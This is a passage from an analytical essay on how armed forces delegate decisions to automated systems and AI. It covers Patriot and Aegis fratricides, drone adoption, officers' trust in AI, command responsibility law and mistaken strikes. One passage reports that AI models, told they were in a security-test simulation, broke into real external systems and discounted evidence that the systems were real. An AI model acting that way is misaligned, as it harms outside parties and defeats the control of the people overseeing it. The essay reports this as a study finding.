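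The term fits the culture around Patriot better than it fits the two shootdowns. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little evidence contradicting the computer. The aircraft was on a missile-like path and did not answer the query, so a sceptical operator with the same screen might have fired too. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in charge because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley dismisses this as hindsight. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

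The loss of skill is a slower problem. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, describe how automation turns operators into supervisors of a process they no longer run. They lose track of what is happening and, with less practice, lose the ability to do the job themselves. They are then slower to notice when something unusual occurs and slower to step in. A highly automated system therefore needs better-trained people, because they have to recognise the rare case that the computer gets wrong.

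The Army assumed the reverse, and after 1991 it cut training and put less experienced soldiers in the crews. Its board of inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little preparation. Hawley concludes that an automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to.

### Patriot and Aegis

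The US Navy's Aegis system can find, track and engage targets much as Patriot can, but the Navy ran it differently. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to show how two organisations built opposite habits around almost the same technology.

The Army made automatic engagement the default and taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Navy relied more on human judgement. Several qualified sailors work on identifying a contact, even when the system could do it for them. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that IFF equipment might be faulty, and told crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply.

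This comparison supports the sceptics' claim that organisations can choose how far to delegate, whatever the technology. But the comparison is imperfect, because a ballistic missile gives a crew less time than most aircraft do, and a cruiser has far more people to share the work than a Patriot battery, where two soldiers ran the engagement from a van. The Navy manual also said that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", which is the inference the Patriot crew made about the Tornado.

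The Navy's approach did not prevent disaster either. In 1988, USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. They might not have fired if they had trusted the system more.

### What the Army learned

The US Air Force, which had operational control of the Army's Patriot units, responded fastest. After the F/A-18 shootdown, it withdrew the units' authority to fire at anything, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. Hawley writes that this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, since a ballistic missile usually arrives before a battery can get permission to fire.

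This is strong evidence of institutional restraint. A military at war gave up much of its use of a weapon that had just stopped nine missiles out of nine, because it feared killing its own pilots. But the restriction did no harm, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Nobody had to choose between following the rule and defending a city or base under attack. The limit was still in place in 2017, but it still hadn't been tested against a heavy bombardment.

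Reforms inside the Army went more slowly. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over engagements and to train in exercises with confusing situations and surprises. The Army also tried out a fire coordination centre for each battalion, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, so that a larger team that could see more of the sky would decide whether to fire.

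In 2005 and 2006 Hawley's group watched a unit prepare for a test of new Patriot software and of this centre. The training was inadequate, and during the test the crews shot down simulated friendly aircraft for many of the same reasons that crews had shot down real ones in Iraq. The official request to release the software nevertheless mostly ignored these problems and reported that all was well.

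By 2017 Hawley saw some progress. The Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, which he thought might be the most important change. It had also added checks before an engagement. Trainees practised on incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the computer's labels. But their courses were not much longer, and the Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became expert. In tests that departed from the script, crews made the old mistakes. The rules required "positive human control", a phrase nobody had clearly defined, and in his experience "a warm body at the system's control station" was often enough to meet this requirement.

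Hawley had predicted the accidents and the Army had ignored him, so he is not a neutral observer. He does not oppose automation, which he thinks is necessary to defend against a saturation attack. Still, his account is detailed and mostly agrees with the other inquiries. It suggests that fear of fratricide can, within days, change who has permission to fire, while the skills people need to make that decision well improve slowly, if at all.

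### Whether human control prevents fratricide

People were nominally in charge of both fatal Patriot engagements in 2003. The crew that shot down the Tornado chose to fire, and according to Central Command, the command centre ordered the shots at the F/A-18. These cases fit badly with the sceptics' argument that armies will keep people in charge because machines kill friendly forces, which armies hate.

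Crews that make their own firing decisions also shoot down friendly aircraft. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group, although it had the larger team and the naval practices that the Army had wanted to copy. Its crew mistook the returning jet for an incoming missile, according to The Washington Times (2025). TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that Yemen's Houthi forces had just launched drones and cruise missiles at the group, earlier than the crew expected. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had no part in planning that night's strikes, Defense-Aerospace reports.

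The Navy's findings, as quoted by Janes, also mention a lack of "forceful backup", the practice of sailors challenging a decision that looks wrong. Investigators judged the loss preventable and thought physical and mental strain might have impaired the watch team, according to Task & Purpose. The crew also tracked a third friendly aircraft that night and correctly held fire. But like the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, the Gettysburg was isolated, had unreliable identification equipment and was expecting missiles, and more human judgement did not make up for the missing information.

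The fighting with Iran in 2026 has added more cases. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirmed that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait on the night of 1–2 March, and that all six crew members survived. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported in September that the Congressional Research Service also counted all three as friendly-fire losses.

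The incident is confirmed as friendly fire, but the weapon responsible is still unconfirmed. Many people first suspected a ground-based missile system. TWZ cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, and Air Data News adds that a single jet may have fired three missiles. If so, the pilot of a crewed aircraft mistakenly shot down three friendly aircraft in one engagement, more than Patriot did in the whole invasion of Iraq.

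An American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Central Command has preliminarily attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The investigation continues, and it is not yet clear whether a weapon hit the F-16.

A handful of accidents cannot show whether people or machines make more of these errors, because nobody has counted the correct decisions on each side. They do show that fear of fratricide is a fear of misidentification. That fear favours human control where people have information that the computer lacks, such as the night's flight plan, and have time to use it. It favours delegation where a machine identifies aircraft more reliably than a tired crew.

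This changes the earlier calculation of when a commander would hand over a decision. That calculation treated the machine's whole chance of error as a loss, but a person doing the same job would also make errors, so only the difference should count. In the example of a war for survival with a less reliable machine, the chance of serious error was 10 per cent. The loss from delegating was 31 and the gain was 20, so the commander kept control. If a human would err 6 per cent of the time, delegating adds only four percentage points to the chance of error. The loss falls to 0.04 × 300 + 1 = 13, which is below the gain, so the commander delegates.

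Fratricide is also unusually easy to recognise. A crew that shoots down a friendly aircraft usually finds out within hours, because a pilot is missing and another service or an ally wants an explanation. That pressure led the Air Force to take away Patriot's authority to fire in 2003. If a government let software widen a war and the war went badly, nobody could show what a human would have decided, so the demand to return control to humans would be much weaker.

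## Officers, pilots and troops: attachment to control and distrust of machines

Officers may refuse to hand a task to a machine because they think it will fail, or because they want to keep the task however well a machine could do it. Distrust should weaken as machines improve, but officers who want to stay in control might refuse even a machine that works perfectly. The two motives are hard to separate in practice, because people whose jobs are at stake find it easy to doubt the machines that would replace them.

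The US Air Force's long reluctance to adopt unmanned aircraft is a common but imperfect example of attachment to control. Pilots on the ground control the Predator and Reaper drones that the Air Force flew over Afghanistan and Iraq, and a person decides on every strike. Airmen who resisted these drones were objecting to moving pilots out of the cockpit, since nobody was proposing to let software choose the targets.

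### The Air Force and the Predator

In 2008 US Defense Secretary Robert Gates told Air Force officers that getting more surveillance aircraft to the war zones had been "like pulling teeth" because people were stuck in their old ways. Three days later he said he had meant the bureaucracy of all three services, FlightGlobal reported.

In *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), the political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald trace such resistance to identity, arguing that each armed service's traditions shape which unmanned weapons it adopts. They call these identities "far more powerful than any capacity-based reasoning" (quoted in *Studies in Intelligence*, a CIA journal, 2026). The journal's reviewer objects that they left out the CIA, which pioneered long-range drones and would have been a good test of whether an organisation without a pilot's identity behaves differently.

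Pilots also had their careers to think about. Between 2006 and 2012, drone pilots were promoted at a lower rate than the average for other pilots at 20 of 24 promotion boards, according to *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019), a report by the GAO, which audits the government for Congress. Air Force officials said this was because commanders had generally assigned their less competitive pilots to drone squadrons. The low rates may therefore be due more to the choice of pilots than to the job itself, but in either case an ambitious pilot had reason to avoid it.

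In *Air Force UAVs*, Ehrhard (2010) rejects the claim that pilots held back drones to protect their jobs. He points out that the Air Force operated secret reconnaissance drones from the early 1960s and flew thousands of drone missions over Southeast Asia. In December 1972, when bad weather hid North Vietnam from other aircraft, it relied almost entirely on drones to see what its bombs had hit. In his account, later drones failed because they could not determine their position cheaply and accurately, and because satellites, crewed aircraft and missiles did the same work better. Ehrhard was an adviser to the Air Force's chief of staff at the time, so he had an interest in clearing the service's name, but he documents the technical failures in detail.

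He also writes that drones never had a constituency at any level of the Air Force, from the flight line up to the chief of staff. That partly reconciles the two accounts. A constituency is a group of people whose careers depend on a weapon. A service will not produce one by sending its weaker pilots to fly drones for a few years before they return to the cockpit.

Several pressures overcame the reluctance. The Predator came from outside the armed services, and at first the Air Force and the Navy declined to run its operations over Bosnia. After it did well there in 1995, Congress backed it and the Army looked likely to get it. General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, then made an all-out bid for the aircraft. "If the Army took Predator, they would just screw it up," he told Ehrhard. The Air Force won control of the Predator, which was still an unreliable prototype. It later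 blocked a plan for ground stations that would have let Army units steer the drones and their cameras.

Attachment to control therefore favoured the new machine once a rival service might own it. Schneider and Macdonald similarly think the Air Force took on drones because it was insecure about its independence, according to *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, a review of their book in Strategic Studies Quarterly. Officers want control to stay with their own organisation, and Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers, disliked locks on its weapons for a similar reason. A general who expects another service or a civilian agency to run an AI planning system may adopt it himself to prevent that.

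Changing drone pilots' careers took longer. In October 2010 General Norton Schwartz, a later Air Force chief of staff, created a separate career field for them to build a group of officers who would support drones, which the service had lacked (Spinetta 2013). From 2013 to 2017 drone pilots were promoted to major and lieutenant colonel at rates similar to those of other pilots. Promotion to colonel remained harder. In 2016 one of five eligible drone pilots was promoted, compared with 32 of 51 fighter pilots, though five people are too few to show much.

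The Air Force was slowest to give way on letting software do most of the flying, the question closest to delegation. One person can control several drones only with this kind of automation. According to War on the Rocks, a defence website, the Air Force resisted it and kept its drone pilots flying by stick and rudder, while the Army, for which piloting is less central, planned to let one operator control two aircraft. Both services had access to the automation, so each service's identity probably explains much of the difference.

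Fogleman could accept uncrewed aircraft without losing any of his own authority. Generals who handed command to a machine would be giving up their own jobs, so they may be more attached to control than anyone was in the Predator's history, though that attachment has never really been tested.

### The troops who call in air strikes

Ground troops' doubts about drones are better evidence of distrust than pilots' doubts, because ground troops had no flying jobs to protect. In 2014 and early 2015 Schneider and Macdonald surveyed about 450 American specialists who direct air strikes or help to do so. Almost 90 per cent preferred an aircraft with a pilot on board when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high.

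In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) distinguish between confidence (the belief that an aircraft can do the mission) and trust (the willingness to use it). They could not determine how much confidence is needed to produce trust. Respondents with more experience of drones liked them slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.308).

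*Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018), written by a group that included experienced drone pilots, criticises the survey on several grounds. Some respondents were observers who had no authority to direct a strike. The survey also predated most of the war against the Islamic State, in which troops called on drones constantly. During the battle for Sirte in Libya, more than 70 per cent of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning near enough to endanger friendly troops, and some landed within 25 metres of them. Respondents had most wanted a pilot overhead when strikes were this close to friendly troops.

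The critics were defending their own profession, and heavy use does not prove preference, because troops call on whatever is available. But people do not usually ask for a missile to land 25 metres from them unless they trust its source. In *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), published by the American think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre had predicted such a change. He traced much of the distrust to the drone's narrow "soda straw" view of the ground, which engineers could improve. If Scharre was right, the distrust was mostly a judgement about equipment and would change as the equipment improved.

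Anderson and colleagues also note that a soldier who calls in a Reaper talks to a human pilot by radio. The survey measured trust in a distant person and cannot show how the same soldiers would feel about software that picked the target.

### How officers and cadets respond to AI

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, an Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed nearly a hundred officers about their trust in AI. The officers were attending the Army and Naval War Colleges, which train future generals and admirals. As he explains in Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, each officer read nine scenarios from a hypothetical war against a major power and rated, on a five-point scale, how much they would trust an AI-enabled weapon or sensor. Lushenko varied nine features of the technology, including its purpose, its accuracy, the degree of human supervision and the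 expected casualties.

The officers' trust fell sharply when a system used lethal force without supervision. It rose when the system was precise, protected friendly troops, spared civilians and complied with international law. A lack of oversight lowered trust even when Lushenko told the officers that China or Russia was adopting the same technology. This is evidence against the claim that fear of a rival will override caution, although the officers were answering a questionnaire rather than facing a rival that was winning a war.

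Some of the caution was badly calibrated. One officer wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" from a strike system with no accountable human. If that means misreading one friendly flight in twenty as hostile, the system would have misidentified about 2,000 friendly flights in Iraq in 2003.

Lushenko repeated the survey with nearly 500 student cadets in November 2023 and found that they trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept a system that misidentified targets if it contributed a lot to the mission. Neither sample was representative, but if the cadets keep these views as they replace today's senior officers, the officer corps will become less cautious about AI.

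A more recent experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measured what people do. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from nine countries. The cadets took part in May 2025 and the civilians in 2022. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave the participant advice, which could be wrong, and the participant could change the answer. The experimenters described some advisers as thoroughly tested and others as still in training.

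The cadets changed their answers after 14 per cent of the advice they received, and the civilians after 23 per cent. (These rates come from the paper's summary tables. Its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, a similar ratio.) The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was untested, but whether the adviser was an AI made little difference to them. The researchers conclude that cadets have better-calibrated trust, perhaps because of their training.

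Part of the gap has a simpler explanation, which is that the cadets were better at the task and so had less reason to change their answers. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, against 52 per cent for the civilians, who did little better than chance. The cadets' attention to testing is stronger evidence than the gap, because it shows that they weighed the quality of the advice. Institutional distrust should work the same way if it is to be useful, but distrust of this kind gives way once somebody produces convincing test results.

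### Prediction, judgement and the purpose of a war

Some scholars argue that machines cannot take over command, however accurate they become. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as where an enemy unit probably is, and judgement means deciding what matters and how much. They argue that as AI makes prediction easier, good data and human judgement become more valuable, because predictions depend on both to be useful. They expect full automation to work where data are reliable and everyone agrees on the goal, but in war the enemy corrupts the data and the goals are often in dispute.

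Suppose, for illustration, that a model compares two plans for taking a town. Plan A has a 70 per cent chance of success and would cost 200 lives, while plan B has a 50 per cent chance and would cost 20. If W is the value of the town measured in lives, plan A is better when

0.7W − 200 > 0.5W − 20

which simplifies to W > 900. The model can estimate every number in the comparison except W. A better model would sharpen the estimates and leave the commander with the same question, which is whether this town is worth more than 900 lives.

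Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2024) that machine learning relies on induction, which generalises from past cases, while command needs abduction. Abduction is reasoning from incomplete and surprising facts to the most plausible explanation. For example, an enemy column that stops short of an undefended bridge may be out of fuel, setting a trap or waiting for a ceasefire, and past cases are a poor guide to which explanation is right. In their view, more data and computing power will not overcome this limitation.

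The objection that AI could never reason by abduction is harder to defend than it was. AI agents in 2026 often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. To do so, they have to work out why a program failed unexpectedly, test the explanation and revise the plan, which looks a lot like abduction. Success in software does not show that AI could command an army, because software is more orderly than war and nobody is trying to deceive the agent.

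Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument holds up better because it can be based on who sets the aims. Even if a system planned a whole campaign brilliantly, someone or something would still have to decide what the campaign was for and what it was worth. That need not be a human, since a machine could estimate the campaign's worth from a government's past choices, and its estimate might be more consistent than a tired cabinet's. People would keep the decision because they think it belongs to them, which is a political reason rather than a technical one.

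To stay in command, humans also have to make decisions as they come up, not only set the aims at the start. An order to hold a province leaves open how many casualties to accept, whether to shell a city and whether to strike across the border. An agent that worked for days without asking again would make these decisions itself.

### Whether the distrust is still justified

Officers have good reason to doubt current systems. Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to answer a question correctly on every attempt and in every slightly altered version, their average score fell to 86 per cent.

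An officer watching one demonstration would see the higher figure, but an army using the system every day would depend on the lower one. Errors also accumulate. If a plan rests on 20 separate judgements and a model gets each right 98 per cent of the time, it gets all 20 right only about 67 per cent of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), assuming the errors are independent and nobody catches them. Agents do catch some of their own mistakes, and human staffs make plenty, so this calculation does not predict how either would perform in war.

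Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a more worrying kind of failure in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In four cases, its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, although Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done.

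This matters for command because armed forces rehearse constantly, often on the same networks and screens they would use in war. A system that follows its briefing even when the evidence contradicts it could carry out a real attack as if it were an exercise. Ordinary tests might not reveal this problem, because the models were competent at the task itself. An officer who distrusts AI for this reason has a stronger case than one who merely thinks it makes too many mistakes.

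### How distrust fades

Distrust is a weak long-term protection because it depends on machines failing often enough for people to notice. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine gets 100 of every 1,000 recommendations wrong and an alert officer catches half of them, so 50 errors get through. A later version makes one error in 1,000, and the officer, who has seen nothing wrong for months, misses it. With one error getting through instead of 50, the army has no reason to go back, even though the officer is no longer an effective check. The change is worthwhile for most tasks, but not if the remaining error could start a war.

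How much people rely on AI varies with how much they know about it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the aircraft experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the excess levelled off among those who knew most. An army that rushes AI tools to everyone could move many officers from slight aversion to over-reliance. Training could then move them into the most knowledgeable group, or it could make them over-rely even more, as it did with the Patriot crews of 2003.

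Even officers who distrust machines can lose control over decisions when their workload is too heavy. Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, expect people in fast AI-supported operations to cope by approving recommendations in bundles, accepting them without scrutiny, or changing the system's settings so that fewer decisions reach them. If a system produces 600 recommendations an hour, an officer has six seconds for each. Approving them in batches of 20 feels more deliberate because each batch gets two minutes, but the officer still has six seconds per recommendation.

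Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons which kill without human approval are probably inevitable in high-intensity war. An army could instead limit the machine's recommendations to the number its officers can examine, and accept that it will strike fewer targets. Distrust is a reason to accept this while the machine is visibly unreliable, but few officers are likely to argue for slowing it down once it has been right for months and the army is losing.

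## Command responsibility and careers, from the Yamashita trial to Kunduz

An officer who trusts a machine may still refuse to let it make a decision, for fear of being blamed if the decision goes wrong. Under the legal doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that the commander failed to prevent or punish. Armed forces also punish failure without a court, by ending careers. Sceptics of full delegation expect both threats to keep officers in control. But fear of blame can also encourage delegation, if officers think they can blame the machine.

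### The law, from Yamashita to Bemba

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japan's army in the Philippines from October 1944 until he surrendered in September 1945. In those months his troops massacred civilians and prisoners of war. Prosecutors charged him with failing in his duty to control his troops, but did not allege that he had ordered the crimes or even known of them. An American military commission of five officers sentenced him to death.

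In 1946 the U.S. Supreme Court let Yamashita's conviction stand. The majority held that the law of war requires commanders to take whatever appropriate measures are within their power to stop their troops from committing war crimes, but it did not weigh the evidence against him. He was executed less than a month later, on 23 February, according to the International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer*.

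The majority relied partly on the Hague Convention of 1907, under which an armed force has the rights of a lawful belligerent only if a person "responsible for his subordinates" commands it. A force commanded by a program might not qualify. But the convention does not specify how much the human commander must decide, so a government might meet the condition by appointing a general who makes very few decisions.

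Later treaties set out what a commander must know to be liable. The main text from 1977 is *Article 86* of Additional Protocol I, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, has separate tests for military and civilian superiors.

- **Article 86:** superiors are liable if they knew of the crime, or had information that should have led them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures against it.
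- **Article 28, military commanders:** they are liable if they knew or, in the circumstances, "should have known", and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures.
- **Article 28, civilian superiors:** they are liable only if they knew or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes.

Suppose a general's staff never passes on complaints about a brutal unit. A strict reading of Article 86 would require prosecutors to show that some warning had reached him. Under Article 28, they could argue that he should have sought the information himself. The ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* treats the difference as small, and warns that superiors who fail to keep themselves informed can be liable under either wording. It adds that this is not strict liability, because the law requires commanders to take only the steps within their power.

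The ICC's best-known case under Article 28 ended in an acquittal, even though the article's "should have known" test looks severe. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, sent his militia into the Central African Republic in 2002, and its members murdered, raped and pillaged. Trial judges convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Two years later the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The ICC (2018) explained that the trial judges had convicted him partly for acts outside the charges and had misjudged what he could have done as "a remote commander sending troops to a foreign country".

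The appeal judges wrote that commanders may weigh benefits and drawbacks when choosing how to prevent crimes. The law professor Diane Marie Amann, in *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question*, objects that this lightens the commander's burden and rewards those who stay away from the field. Miles Jackson, in the same collection, thinks the judgment created no new legal rule about distance. Even if Jackson is right, defence lawyers now have a precedent for treating distance as a difficulty. An officer who supervises autonomous weapons from a distant headquarters could argue that he too was far from the field, and that he would have lost the battle if he had slowed the machines down.

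Article 28 also does not ordinarily cover many of the armed forces most likely to use AI in command, because the United States, Russia and China have not joined the ICC.

### Why the doctrine fits a machine badly

Command responsibility depends on a crime by a subordinate, and a machine cannot commit one. If an autonomous drone hunting for enemy headquarters attacks a field hospital, the drone has not committed a crime. In *Mind the Gap*, Human Rights Watch (2015), which campaigns for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sets out four legal obstacles.

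1. **There is no crime.** A crime requires both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. The drone has destroyed a hospital but intended nothing, so there is no subordinate's crime for its commander to answer for.
2. **The commander may not have known.** A drone that announced its target and waited for a veto would not be fully autonomous. Any warning would have to come from earlier failures, and it is unclear whether one robot's failure would put a commander on notice about others of the same model. It probably should if they run the same software, since every copy would have the same fault.
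3. **Nobody can punish the drone, and it may be too fast to stop.** That leaves little of the commander's duty to prevent or punish.
4. **The commander may lack effective control.** Courts look for a real ability to control subordinates, which a broken radio link or a very fast attack would remove.

The last two obstacles give commanders a perverse incentive to delegate, because a commander who does so gives up the power that would have made him liable. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion on Yamashita cites a 1901 American military order, which held that an officer could not be guilty of failing to prevent a murder unless he had "the power to prevent" it. Prosecutors could still bring a case over the decision to switch the drone on, but Human Rights Watch thinks a person who deployed it would be directly liable only if he or she meant to commit a crime.

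The philosopher Robert Sparrow considers it unethical to use autonomous weapons unless someone can be held responsible for the weapons' decisions. Critics call the missing responsibility an "accountability gap". In 2023 the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller replied in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the same gap exists for human soldiers. If the wind carries bombs aimed at a military base into a nearby village, the bombardier has committed no war crime. A soldier who destroys an ambulance in the honest belief that it is a tank has not committed one either, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. Because neither subordinate committed a crime, their commanders are not liable either.

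Heller also thinks that critics exaggerate how hard it is to find a culprit among the many people who build and use an autonomous weapon. If a programmer knew that the software confused police uniforms with military ones and the officer who used it did not, a court could still convict the programmer. Prosecutors would not always need to name the culprits, because an international tribunal ruled in the case of Naser Orić that it is enough to show that the culprits belonged to a group under the commander's control. An officer who keeps using a weapon after it has attacked civilians unpredictably can hardly plead ignorance if it happens again.

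This is a good reply to the claim that the gap justifies a ban, but it also implies that command responsibility can give officers a reason to delegate to machines. Soldiers kill prisoners out of anger or revenge, and those are the crimes for which commanders have stood trial. A machine's errors are more likely to be accidents. A general who replaced a thousand soldiers with machines would therefore remove many of the cases in which a court could convict him, even if the machines killed just as many civilians.

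The doctrine also leaves out much of what matters in command, because it applies only to war crimes. Shooting down a friendly aircraft by mistake is not one. A program could bomb an enemy's airfields and disastrously widen a war without breaking any rule about targets, and a commander could not be held liable under the doctrine for failing to prevent it.

### Relief from command

Officers have more reason to fear their own superiors than a war-crimes court. A superior who loses confidence in an officer can relieve that officer of command without proving a crime, and the US Navy is known for doing so. Filler explains in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) that under Navy regulations a captain answers for the ship even when she is away from the bridge. If negligence causes a collision while she is asleep, she loses her command because she failed to build a crew that could act responsibly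 without her.

The Navy applied this rule in 2017, when two of its destroyers collided with merchant ships in the western Pacific. Seven sailors died on USS Fitzgerald in June and ten on USS John S. McCain in August. The Fitzgerald's captain was in his cabin during the collision, and the Navy relieved him two months later. It dismissed the admiral commanding the Seventh Fleet two days after the second collision.

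The courts were slower and achieved less. In January 2018 the Navy announced charges against both captains, including negligent homicide, but it later dropped the homicide charges. The McCain's captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. In 2019 the Navy dropped its criminal case against the Fitzgerald's captain, who received a letter of censure. In Bemba's case, the final judgment came 15 years after the crimes.

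Relief from command suits machine failures better than criminal law does. Criminal law generally requires a guilty mind, which software lacks, but an admiral can relieve an officer of command for trusting bad software. Relief could also cover fratricide and unwanted escalation, which command responsibility mostly leaves out. But it depends on what superiors choose to punish, and they may be far more lenient about a mistaken attack than about a collision.

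### Three mistaken attacks

People made the decision to fire in each of these American attacks, and each killed civilians.

| Attack | Deaths | Main official finding | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, July 1988 | 290 | The crew mistook an airliner for a fighter under the stress of combat | A censure of one officer, which the defence secretary had withdrawn |
| Kunduz hospital, October 2015 | 42 | Human errors, made worse by failures of equipment and procedure | Administrative penalties for 16 people and no criminal charges |
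| Kabul, August 2021 | 10 | An honest mistake that broke no law | None |

The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the official inquiry found the Vincennes' attack on the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf was not deliberate, and that the United States apologised and offered the families compensation. Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci approved the findings but ordered the one reported censure withdrawn, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The captain, Will Rogers, later received the Legion of Merit for his service in command of the ship.

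The crew's mistaken report that the climbing airliner was descending may have come from a trap in the ship's Aegis software, described in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, and not simply from people misreading the system. Rogers asked about the contact by its computer-assigned number, 4474. By then the computer had given the airliner a different number and reassigned 4474 to an American jet elsewhere over the Gulf, so the answer that 4474 was descending was true of the jet but not of the airliner. *The Vicennes incident*, a study from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines how far this mix-up could explain the error.

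The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides had correctly judged the contact to be an airliner. He did not warn the Vincennes because he assumed that its better radar gave it better information.

On 3 October 2015 the crew of an American gunship set out to attack a Taliban-held building in the Afghan city of Kunduz, but instead attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. According to the US military's investigation, the gunship had moved away from the city to avoid a missile threat, and from that distance its targeting system pointed at an empty field. The crew chose the hospital because it resembled the description of the target. When the aircraft came closer, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept the hospital as their target.

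About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had a no-strike list that included the hospital, but they did not notice the match. A simple program could have compared the coordinates with the list in well under a second. Such a check would have left people in command and might have saved 42 lives.

After the Kunduz hospital strike, the US military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with penalties ranging from retraining to removal from command. Investigators found breaches of the law of armed conflict, but the military did not call them war crimes because nobody had meant to attack a hospital. This is the accountability gap Heller describes, and it arose even though humans made every decision.

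The team behind the Kabul drone strike had far more time. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing killed 13 American service members at the airport, the team followed a white car by drone for about eight hours. They believed the driver was preparing another attack and fired a missile at him. He was an aid worker, and the strike killed him and nine others, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. In December the Pentagon announced that it would punish nobody.

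These three attacks killed 342 people and led to far fewer dismissals than two collisions that killed 17 sailors. The comparison is rough, because superiors judge officers more leniently for decisions in combat than for handling ships in peacetime. But an officer deciding whether to let a machine fire would also be in combat and could expect the same leniency.

Rogers was treated far better than the captain of USS Stark, who lost his career after his ship failed to fire in the same waters little more than a year earlier. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the Stark's crew had been careless in many ways. Still, an officer who compared them might conclude that firing too soon is safer for a career than firing too late, which is an argument for automatic fire.

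### How blame reaches the nearest operator

Before the findings on the Vincennes came out, senior naval officers feared that the disaster would discredit Aegis, but the inquiry blamed the crew, as Time reported in *blaming men not machines*. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this is common when people and automated systems fail together. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought and managed it.

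One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and the first newspaper reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in the system, and the indirect reading the operators relied on was wrong. Managers had also put off repairing a pipe filter that had caused trouble for weeks. The operators made serious mistakes, but they had much less control over events than the headlines suggested.

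The McCain collision followed a similar pattern. Sailors using a touchscreen console unknowingly moved the steering from one station to another and thought the ship had lost steering. The Navy punished the captain and a chief petty officer responsible for training on the console. Federal accident investigators later put more of the blame on the Navy's own oversight and training, and the Navy decided to bring back physical throttles on its destroyers.

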